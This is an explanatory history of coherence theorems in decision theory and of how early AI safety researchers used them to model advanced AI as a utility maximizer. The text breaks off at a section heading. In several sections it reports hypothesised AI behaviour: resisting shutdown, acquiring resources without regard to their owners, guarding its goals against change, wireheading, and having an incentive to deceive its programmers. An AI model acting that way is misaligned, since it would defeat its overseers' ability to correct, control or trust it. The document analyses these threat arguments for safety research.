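# Coherence theorems and the early preference for agent theory over machine learning in AI safety

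## What coherence theorems say

Coherence theorems belong to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Each starts with consistency rules for an agent's preferences or beliefs. Some show that an agent who follows the rules acts as though maximizing the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Others show that an agent who breaks the rules can end up with a guaranteed loss. The best-known results date from the 1920s to the 1950s. From about 2007, a small group of researchers worried about advanced AI used the theorems to predict how a very capable machine would behave.

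Many of these researchers worked at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to know how an AI far more capable than any that then existed would reason and choose, and they studied this mostly with mathematics rather than experiments on the learning systems of the day. How much the theorems supported that choice of method depends on what they prove.

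### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference compares two options. Write A ≽ B when the chooser likes A at least as much as B. If that holds in one direction only, the chooser strictly prefers A; if it holds in both, the chooser is indifferent. An outcome is a way things can turn out, and a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. "A 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing" is a lottery, and so, trivially, is a sure million. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If a lottery yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

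EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

"Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility", an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it.

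So the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, and they measure willingness to gamble. For the first walker, carrying the umbrella is halfway between the worst and best outcomes, so this walker would swap it for a gamble between those two with any better than even chance of the best. For the second walker, it is a third of the way up, so any chance of the best outcome above one in three would be enough. Utility in this sense represents such trade-offs. It need not measure pleasure, and it isn't money.

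### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers need not come first. They began with bare preferences among lotteries and required four things of them. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to the theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), states the axioms in roughly this form, where pA + (1−p)C means a lottery with chance p of A and otherwise C:

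- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p the chooser is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a game takes place. Independence requires the player to prefer the same move before the flip as after it, because the move makes no difference if the game is off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, though it looks like a formality.

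The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B.

In outline, the proof assigns the best outcome utility 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome in between, continuity supplies a probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a lottery with its equivalent best-or-worst gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the chooser wants it as high as possible.

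The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change any of the agent's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. The theorem therefore determines utilities only up to scale and zero point. Ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful because they are the same on every such scale, but a utility of 7 means nothing by itself.

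### Taxis and pennies

The standard illustration of transitivity in the AI safety literature is a traveller in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, an explainer site that Yudkowsky helped to start, the traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each ride to a preferred city. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller takes three rides and ends up back there, $150 poorer and willing to repeat the trip. No utility function fits these preferences, because Berkeley's utility would have to be higher than itself. The article credits the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In his 2008 talk, later published as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), the cities were Memphis, New York and Chicago.

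The traveller is caught in what decision theorists call a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable when offered but add up to a sure loss. The round trip is a dominated strategy because staying put would have been better in one respect and worse in none.

Independence requires a subtler example. The French economist Maurice Allais devised one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky used a simplified version in a 2016 lecture at Stanford (transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*) and discussed it at more length in a 2017 explainer, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The example consists of two pairs of gambles.

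| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Second pair | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take A from the first pair and B from the second. Either choice is fine alone. Together they fit no utility function, whatever the player thinks money is worth. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first choice requires

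u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀

and the second requires

0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀ > 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀

Subtracting 0.5u₀ from both sides of the second line and doubling gives 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀ > u₁, which contradicts the first line. A consistent player should choose B both times if the step from $1 million to $5 million is worth more than one-ninth as much as the step from nothing to $1 million, and A both times if it is worth less.

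The contradiction arises because the second pair is the first pair made conditional on a coin flip, which halves the chances of winning from 100% to 50% and from 90% to 45%. Yudkowsky turns this into a loss with a switch that starts at A. In a minute a coin will be flipped. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets whichever option of the first pair the switch selects. Before the flip, the player faces the second pair, prefers B, and pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, the player now faces the first pair, prefers the sure million, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. The switch is where it started, and the player has lost two cents. If the coin lands heads, the player wins nothing and has lost one cent. In both cases the player would have done better to leave the switch alone.

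### A theorem is one thing and a pump is another

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a representation theorem. It shows when a set of choices can be described as maximizing expected utility, and it doesn't involve losses. People in the field often confused it with these stories about exploitation. In his talk, Omohundro described the expected utility theorem as showing that an agent must behave as an expected-utility maximizer or be open to losing resources for nothing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticized this confusion in 2023 in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley points out that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions about how the agent trades, and those could be false. Yudkowsky concedes part of this in a footnote to his explainer, where he calls its demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

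The result depends on the assumptions. For example, the pump fails if the taxi rider knows in advance that exactly three rides are on offer. The rider can see that they would accept the last ride, from San Jose to Berkeley, so taking the second ride means ending up in Berkeley. They would rather stop in San Francisco, having paid $50 for one trip they wanted. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the method, Gustafsson (2022) grants that foresight blocks the simple version and rebuilds the pump to survive it. In a Bay Area version with free rides, the rider starts in Berkeley and may pay a small fee to stay there for good. A rider who declines may move to San Jose, and one who declines that too gets a last choice between San Francisco and Berkeley. The rider would pick San Francisco at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between San Jose and San Francisco, and the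 rider would pick San Jose. The first step is therefore a choice between Berkeley with a fee and San Jose. The rider prefers Berkeley even with the fee, and so pays to stay there, although refusing every offer would have kept Berkeley for free.

The same change makes the penny example work against a player with foresight. Such a player won't pay to move the switch to B, knowing it will go back to A if the coin lands tails. But suppose the switch starts at B and the player can pay a penny to lock it there. The player prefers B now but expects to switch to A after tails, and so pays for the lock. Someone who could leave the switch alone would get B for free.

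The disagreement is over "simply leave it alone." A player who makes a plan before the flip and sticks to it loses nothing, even while violating independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post from March 2026, defends such players, building on a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that independence follows from two conditions together: carrying out one's plans, and ignoring, at each step, every branch that can no longer happen. Without the second condition, the money pump no longer works. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how an agent might stick to a plan against its later preferences and finds all of them implausible. That may be right about what rationality requires, but it settles less about machines, since an engineer could presumably build a system that sticks to its plans whether or not doing so is rational.

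The argument for continuity is weaker still. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for the second candy bar. Gustafsson finds only "almost" a money pump against such a person, because the exploiter collects a fixed fee but runs an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something in return. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) presents a new money pump against people who avoid or seek out gambles with unknown odds. It does not assume that agents who have already chosen irrationally expect to choose rationally afterwards.

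Dutch books are the counterpart for beliefs. In the simplest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bettor is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. The bettor will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for one worth $1 if it is false, spending $1.02 on tickets that together pay exactly $1. For beliefs, there is a theorem about losing. Betting prices that break the laws of probability always allow a set of bets with a guaranteed loss, and a converse theorem shows that prices that obey those laws don't, at least for finite sets of bets. However, the loss is certain only if the bets go ahead, and the encyclopedia's main entry, which has the same title, adds that a bettor can refuse to bet. It also notes that a bookie who took the other side of the same bets would give the bettor a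 sure gain. Dutch books constrain only beliefs, not preferences.

Two other theorems come up often in the debate. Leonard Savage's 1954 representation theorem derives both the chooser's utilities and degrees of belief from preferences among acts, so it doesn't need probabilities to be given. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, unlike Savage's, concerns domination. Roughly, it says that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. Thornley notes that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

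### What the mathematics leaves open

The theorems don't specify which preferences an agent should have. The taxi rider can stop the losses by ranking the three cities in any order, and an agent that maximizes paperclips satisfies the axioms as well as a morally good agent does.

The axioms also don't fix what counts as an outcome. If the rider enjoys taxis, or cares about the route as well as the destination, then "Berkeley after a nice drive" is a different outcome from "Berkeley", and the money spent on going in a circle wasn't wasted. The Allais player might likewise value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that people can value such feelings, but doubts that one minute of comfort is worth much when millions of dollars are at stake. That is a judgment about which values are sensible, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. If there is no limit on how finely outcomes can be distinguished,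 any behaviour fits some utility function.

The theorems also leave open how an agent makes its choices. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator named Robert who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every one above $600,000, and never meets anything in between. An observer could describe him as valuing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, and both would fit his choices. Robert may have no figure in mind, and may even find the idea of one offensive. A utility function can therefore describe an agent's choices without being represented inside the agent, so a designer who wants to know how a machine will compute its choices needs more than the theorems.

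### Agent theory and machine learning

The theorems were attractive for thinking about machines that nobody had built, in large part because they don't depend on how a machine works. Agent theory asks what an ideal reasoner would do, given certain goals and beliefs, whatever the reasoner is made of. Omohundro told the 2008 audience that it didn't matter whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures would act on all of them. In machine learning, by contrast, engineers take a particular system and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data or its actions earn more of a reward signal, and then test it to find out what it does.

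At Stanford, Yudkowsky argued that the coherence results justify talking about advanced agents in terms of utility functions "rather than framing our discussion in terms of Q-learning", a standard method by which a program learns from trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. An earlier paper from the institute, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, had set aside "today's reinforcement learning agents", which pursue expected reward and might hijack the reward signal. It instead discussed an AI with a utility function over states of the world.

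## 2001 to 2012: Advanced AI pictured as a rational economic agent

Yudkowsky was designing AI around something like a utility function several years before anyone in this group argued that coherence would require every capable machine to have one. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was his book-length sketch of an AI that would stay benevolent while it rewrote its own code. The AI would have a few top-level goals and would value anything else only as far as it predicted that it would help achieve them. This resembles expected-utility maximization, but Yudkowsky offered it mainly as a sensible way to build a mind. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recount in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that in 2004 he proposed a top-level goal for the first self-improving AI, which was to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or roughly what people would want if they knew more and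 thought faster.

In 2007, Omohundro made the stronger claim that advanced AI would turn into a utility maximizer almost whatever its designers did. He had done research on neural networks and by then ran a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build software that could improve itself. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on the rational agent of microeconomics. A companion paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), came out in a conference volume the following February and focused on the harmful behaviour he expected to result.

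### From chess robot to utility maximizer

Omohundro's argument starts with a system that already has a goal. He defined such a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish that goal, and his usual example was a robot built to win chess games. A capable enough robot could change its own program. A better algorithm would help it win games for the rest of its existence, but an edit that accidentally changed its goal would do damage for just as long. The robot therefore has a reason to study itself before editing anything, and to work out exactly what its goal is, since its programmers may have left that implicit in complicated code.

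Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid such changes. If the programmers lock the robot out of its machine code, the lock is one more obstacle to playing better chess. If they give it a revulsion at editing itself, it might build a second machine to do the new computations, or add a layer of software on top of its old program and edit that instead.

A realistic system also has competing goals. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and a utility function is a general way of recording such trade-offs. Omohundro adapted the coherence theorems to argue that these trade-offs should be consistent. In the talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro 2007), he granted that nobody could assume that a machine with a complicated history would obey a list of axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that a machine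 wastes resources when it breaks them. Anything a machine does uses up space, time, matter or free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work. Omohundro called a disposition a "vulnerability" if it uses up these resources with no benefit by the machine's own standards.

Some vulnerabilities arise in choices with known outcomes, like the taxi rider's circular trip. Others arise in gambles, where the odds are either known, as in roulette, or estimated by each bettor, as in a horse race. As Omohundro stated the theorem, a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, which maximizes expected utility and revises its probabilities as evidence comes in.

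Omohundro then used a story about a bird to explain why a machine would get rid of its vulnerabilities. The bird saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival, and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection removes irrational behaviour only in situations that arise, and the bird's ancestors hadn't lived among shiny bumpers. Competition in a market has a similar limit. A self-improving machine could instead inspect its own design and repair flaws that had never harmed it, though Omohundro added that it would do so only where the repair didn't take too many resources.

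Later versions of the coherence argument replace self-modification with training. Engineers reward good performance, and wasteful habits are supposed to disappear because they score badly. By Omohundro's own distinction, though, training is more like the bird's evolution than like self-improvement, because it corrects only failures that hurt performance in situations the system meets. According to his argument, self-improvement would correct failures more thoroughly, but only in a machine that can already understand and rewrite its own program.

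The argument so far describes a machine that behaves as if it had a utility function. Omohundro said the machine must also represent this function explicitly, which the theorem doesn't show. He reasoned that later versions of the machine will modify themselves too, and can do so in a way that serves its present goals only if those goals are clear. A machine that values books but hasn't recorded this precisely might end up burning them after a mutation or a malicious suggestion.

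Once the function is explicit, the machine has a strong reason to protect it, because a future self with a different utility function would work towards different ends. Omohundro expected such a machine to make copies of its utility function and lock them away in safe places. He listed three exceptions:

- A machine might have a utility function that refers to itself, for example one that counts the time during which its stored utility function equals zero. Such a machine does best by overwriting the stored function.
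- If the function takes up a lot of memory, the machine might delete parts that it never expects to use.
- A machine facing an opponent might add a taste for costly revenge and show the opponent its new code, so that its threats become credible.

He regarded all three as odd cases and was also fairly relaxed about "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own measure of success, as a laboratory rat does when it neglects food to press a lever wired to its pleasure centre. A chess robot told to maximize the number in its "games won" register would just increase the number. He thought a robot whose utility function referred to actual games would have no reason to do this. The talk doesn't address the harder question of how to make a machine's goal refer to actual games.

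### The drives

Omohundro then asked what a rational machine would do with almost any goal, and named four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. A chess-playing robot can't win games while switched off, so it would resist being switched off even though nobody programmed it to value survival. It would also try to acquire more matter and energy, because they help with nearly any goal, and it would have no built-in concern for whoever owns them now.

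The efficiency drive shows how much detail Omohundro hoped to extract from economics. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro 2007), he considered two programs that share a fixed amount of memory S. If one gets s and the other gets S − s, and their running times are T₁(s) and T₂(S − s), the total running time is lowest when

T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s)

which means that a little more memory would speed up both programs equally. (This assumes that each program gains less and less from extra memory.) If one would gain more, the machine should move memory to it from the other. Omohundro applied the same rule to processor time, to which theorems are worth storing, and even to the sizes of the heart and lungs. It tells a designer a good deal about a perfect optimizer. Whether any real machine would come close to one depends on the earlier steps.

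### Weak points in the argument

Omohundro's argument starts from its most important assumption, that the system already has a goal, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. The theorems can't supply that goal. A program that produces an answer when asked, and has no preferences about what happens afterwards, has no reason to make its preferences consistent. In 2012 this point became the subject of a dispute over "tool AI", software meant to inform people rather than act for them.

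Omohundro's argument also has a gap. A machine that discovers its preferences run in a circle must drop at least one of them to break the circle, but the circle doesn't determine which. Each step around the circle also looks like an improvement to the machine, so it will count the trip as a waste only if it separately cares about the time or money. Repairing the preferences may involve choosing new values, which a machine that guards its goals might be wary of doing, although Omohundro's word "irrationality" makes the repair sound like fixing a bug.

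Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh raised a similar worry in *AI prediction case study 5*, a forum version of part of their paper *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They found strong support for a weaker version of Omohundro's thesis, that an AI of generic design could develop these drives. They thought the stronger version, that it very likely would, needs further assumptions, because the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation, so a real machine could get only part of the benefit. A maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, so a machine that didn't fully understand its own values might judge it too dangerous to become one. An agent that is exploitable in theory may also lose little in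 practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same obvious swindle. A group of agents might also agree to stay a little irrational in order to get along.

They also offered humans as counterexamples, since many people make no effort to become more rational and some actively avoid it. A commenter under the post objected that someone who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as any sensible agent would. That seems right about pleasure, but it doesn't answer the point about exploitation, which damages the coherence argument more because it removes most of the pressure that was supposed to make a nearly consistent machine fully consistent. The three authors still thought Omohundro's agent was a useful simplification, comparable to supply and demand curves in economics. A designer who expected a particular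 AI to behave differently could at least be asked to explain why.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom kept Omohundro's drives but left out most of the coherence argument. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) credited Omohundro with pioneering work and set out the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though they have instrumental reasons to do it.

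The thesis requires only that an agent has goals and is good at working out how to reach them, even if some of its preferences are inconsistent. Bostrom doubted that all agents would have reason to become consistent. He wrote that Dutch books give no "strong general instrumental reasons" to remove every incoherence in one's beliefs. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by leaving some incoherences in place, and it saves the effort of finding them.

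Maximization does matter in one of Bostrom's examples. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips would need few resources if it stopped once it was reasonably sure of having 32. But an expected-utility maximizer can always raise the probability a little by counting the paperclips again, and then checking the count. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent keeps checking, and acquiring resources to check with, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Because this conclusion depends on the agent being a maximizer, the coherence argument, if it worked, would make the danger considerably more general. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI later tried to put the case for such subgoals into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where they called the existing arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical".

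### Proofs and opaque methods

Omohundro's claim that the same pressures act on every design is a reason to skip the details of machine learning. It doesn't explain why one should avoid building AI out of neural networks, since on his account they would converge like any other design. The writers of these years had wanted to avoid neural networks because they sought a machine whose workings people could understand and, if possible, prove theorems about.

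Omohundro's version came from ordinary software engineering. His Stanford talk began with a list of disasters, including a $500 million rocket lost to an overflow error and hospital patients killed by faulty radiation software. He had once worked on about 30 lines of parallel code that fifteen researchers and graduate students examined over about six months before one of them noticed a fatal timing error. After that, he no longer wanted people to judge whether code was correct. He proposed a system that would take a precise specification of a task, a description of the hardware and the likely inputs, and write code that was provably correct and as fast as possible. Machine learning had a small role in this design, such as estimating which inputs were common or how well the computer's memory would perform.

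Omohundro pointed to a theoretical model, a program that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2002. It runs the best known method for a problem while searching for a proof that another method is faster, and switches when it finds one. Every change it makes to itself therefore comes with a proof. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible algorithm, but Omohundro acknowledged that nobody could use it in practice.

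Yudkowsky worried more about an AI's goals than about bugs in its code. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he argued that a Friendly AI would have to keep precisely the same goal through repeated rounds of self-improvement. He thought the strongest techniques then available were unsuited to this. Users of neural networks couldn't tell how the networks reached their decisions. Evolutionary programming varies programs at random and keeps the ones that perform best. The resulting code usually does what its makers asked for under test conditions, but it may also do something else.

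The standard is so strict because even a small risk per rewrite compounds over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of leaving the goals intact, the chance that they survive a thousand rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, since a machine that still had the right goals would check its own work. But a designer who expects a long series of rewrites, with no chance to step in, has good reason to want more than a test that the system usually passes. This reasoning depends on expecting many rewrites, not on a coherence theorem.

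Muehlhauser and Helm drew on the same chapter when they considered letting a machine learn ethics from examples. They objected that the machine might learn a coincidental pattern in its examples, and that a superintelligent machine would bring about situations unlike anything in them. To illustrate the problem, they quoted an old story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well on the first photographs, including ones held back from training, but failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, and it may be a legend, but networks can make this kind of mistake. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe".

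Much of their own chapter shows that making a goal explicit does not make it safe. They imagine an all-powerful genie that enforces, to the letter, whatever moral theory people give it. Told explicitly to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience. Their answer is to look for the values people would hold after reflection. For this they return to machine learning, which they suggest using to infer preferences from human behaviour and brain activity. They speculate that, although people's choices violate the axioms, one of the brain's several systems for assigning value might contain something like a hidden utility function.

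Muehlhauser and Helm also set aside the reinforcement learners of the day for reasons unrelated to coherence. They worried about wireheading, and they thought such an agent might never become superintelligent because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. They also cited arguments that a reinforcement learner can't have goals about the state of the world, only about its reward. But an agent that maximizes expected reward satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with total reward as its utility, so the theorems gave no grounds for preferring the architecture they had in mind.

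### What machine learning could do at the time

The systems that these writers passed over were narrow. Around 2007, machine learning filtered spam, ranked search results and recommended films. Neural networks were out of favour with many researchers, who got better results from other statistical methods. The most famous success of reinforcement learning was a backgammon program from the early 1990s. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on fast search and rules that its engineers had largely tuned by hand. Hall (2007) observed in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. Omohundro knew of at least five groups working on self-improving systems but said that no such system yet existed.

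So it was reasonable in 2008 to doubt that the learning methods of the day would lead to the machines that Yudkowsky and Omohundro worried about. But the alternative had no better evidence, since nobody had built a capable AI from proofs and explicit utility functions either. Some people who took the same dangers seriously chose to pursue learning methods. The computer scientist Shane Legg had defined intelligence by expected performance across reinforcement learning problems, a definition that Muehlhauser and Helm considered only a preliminary step. In 2010 Legg helped to found DeepMind, a London company that set out to build general AI from learning systems. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the main annual contest in image recognition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

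## 2013 to 2016: A research agenda about idealized agents

While researchers in image recognition were switching to neural networks, MIRI turned to mathematical logic. At a workshop in November 2012, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and two others worked on how a machine that rewrites itself could prove that its next version is trustworthy. They refined the work at another workshop in April 2013, according to the announcement of the draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. At the end of 2014, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) combined this problem with five others into a technical agenda for MIRI, and a more detailed paper accompanied each topic. In July 2016, MIRI updated *Our new technical research agenda overview* to announce a new title for the agenda, beginning "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from a second agenda,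 on machine learning, that MIRI would pursue in parallel.

The agenda starts from three questions. How can people build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it? How can they specify beneficial goals formally? And how can they ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since early versions will contain mistakes? Four of the six topics address the first question, under the heading "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD). The other two are learning what to value and corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction.

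### Four tests for a problem

In the retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave four tests for choosing problems:

- Tractable: researchers can make progress now, without a working design for a smarter-than-human machine.
- Uncrowded: few people are working on the problem already. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out, because it had a thriving research community.
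- Focused: a solution would help people align a powerful system in particular, and not just build one.
- Unsafe to delegate: nobody could safely leave the problem to an early advanced AI. A capable machine could improve computer vision for its makers, and would have its own reasons to want better vision. But it would be foolish to ask a machine with an incentive to deceive its programmers to remove that incentive.

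The four HRAD topics fit the third test least well. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that decision theory and reasoning about logic sound like general AI research. They argued that a flawed theory of decisions might be enough to build a very capable machine, but that people would need a better one before they could trust it. Their case depends heavily on this argument, because a theory useful to everyone building AI would otherwise seem to fail the test.

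None of the tests mentions coherence or requires the problems to concern idealized agents. The focus on idealized agents came from a view about what it takes to understand a problem, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrated with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must contain a hidden person. He reasoned that a calculating machine goes through a fixed series of steps, whereas in chess nothing fixes the opponent's next move. Poe was right about the hidden person but wrong that no machine could play. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. Deep Blue was still 47 years away, but from then on people knew what practical chess programs had to approximate. In the 2016 Stanford talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky concluded that people who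 can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power don't yet understand what they are asking for.

Soares and Fallenstein softened one claim when they revised the agenda. In 2014 they wrote that when mistakes can cost lives, it is crucial "that the theory come first". In the later version, only "certain theoretical insights" had to come first.

### An agent inside its own world

Shannon could describe perfect chess because the rules define every possible position. For an agent in the real world, someone has to specify the possible worlds and how likely each is. Ray Solomonoff gave an answer in 1964 for a simple case, a reasoner that sees a string of bits and has to predict the next one. The possible worlds are all computer programs that output bits. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. The reasoner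 discards every program whose output contradicts the bits seen so far and predicts the next bit using the weights of the rest.

Hutter added actions and rewards in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program q that could be its environment and fits its history so far. For each policy π, which is a complete plan for responding to whatever happens, it works out the total reward V(q, π) that the policy would earn in that environment. It then follows the policy that maximizes

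Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(q, π)

where the sum runs over all the surviving programs. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence grew out of the same set-up.

No computer can run AIXI, since it would have to finish a calculation about infinitely many programs. Every world that AIXI considers is a program that a computer could run, so none of those worlds can contain AIXI. It treats itself as something outside the world that only receives observations from it and sends actions to it. It could predict that its inputs will go blank when an anvil falls on its computer, but not that its own reasoning will stop. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later surveyed the difficulties that follow when an agent is part of its environment, such as having to fit its model of the world inside that world.

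Soares and Fallenstein posed the technical problem as "naturalized induction". They asked which possible worlds contain a given algorithm, and what it would mean for such a reasoner to prefer simpler ones. They also argued that because AIXI's reward depends on its observations, a very capable version would be prone to wireheading. Its designers would rather give it a goal about the world, such as making diamond. They could define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, but the agent's model of the world might be a program based on quantum physics, with nothing in it labelled "atom". Soares and Fallenstein called the task of finding the diamond in such a model "ontology identification".

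Neither problem requires a maximizer. Solomonoff's reasoner only predicts, and a machine whose goal was a single diamond would still have to recognize it. Soares and Fallenstein introduced the topic in terms of expected utility, but they used it as a way for designers to score an agent, which leaves open how the agent itself chooses. AIXI was a convenient model because its mathematics already existed.

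### What would happen if

The next topic, decision theory, includes a problem that the coherence theorems leave open. An agent should list its possible actions, work out what would happen after each one, and take the action with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein saw a difficulty in the second step. An agent that is a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. To compare that action with the others, it needs to evaluate worlds in which its program outputs something that it mathematically doesn't output.

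They illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets three years. The agent plays against an exact copy of itself in another cell. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed, because nothing it does can physically affect that choice. Confessing then saves a year whatever the copy does, so both confess and serve two years. But identical programs can't choose differently. An agent that takes this into account compares one year for silence with two for confessing, and stays silent.

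Soares and Fallenstein also asked what the agent should do in a less extreme case, where the other program matches its choice only 98% of the time. If that rate holds whichever action the agent chooses, staying silent leads to an average of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 years in prison, and confessing leads to 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1.96. Causal reasoning still favors confessing. Both approaches maximize expected utility with the same utilities, but they assign different probabilities to the outcomes of each action. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't settle which probabilities are right, because it starts with lotteries whose probabilities are already given. An agent could therefore satisfy all four axioms and still confess when facing an exact copy of itself, which would get it two years instead of one.

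Soares and Fallenstein thought the most promising lead was Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy for responding to observations instead of one action at a time. They still had no general account of how to imagine a program doing something it doesn't do.

Of the four HRAD topics, this one comes closest to presupposing a maximizer. The stated goal was a procedure that "always identifies the best action available", relative to some set of preferences. However, the puzzle about counterfactuals would remain without maximization, because a machine that chose any action with good enough results would also have to predict those results.

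### Uncertainty about logic

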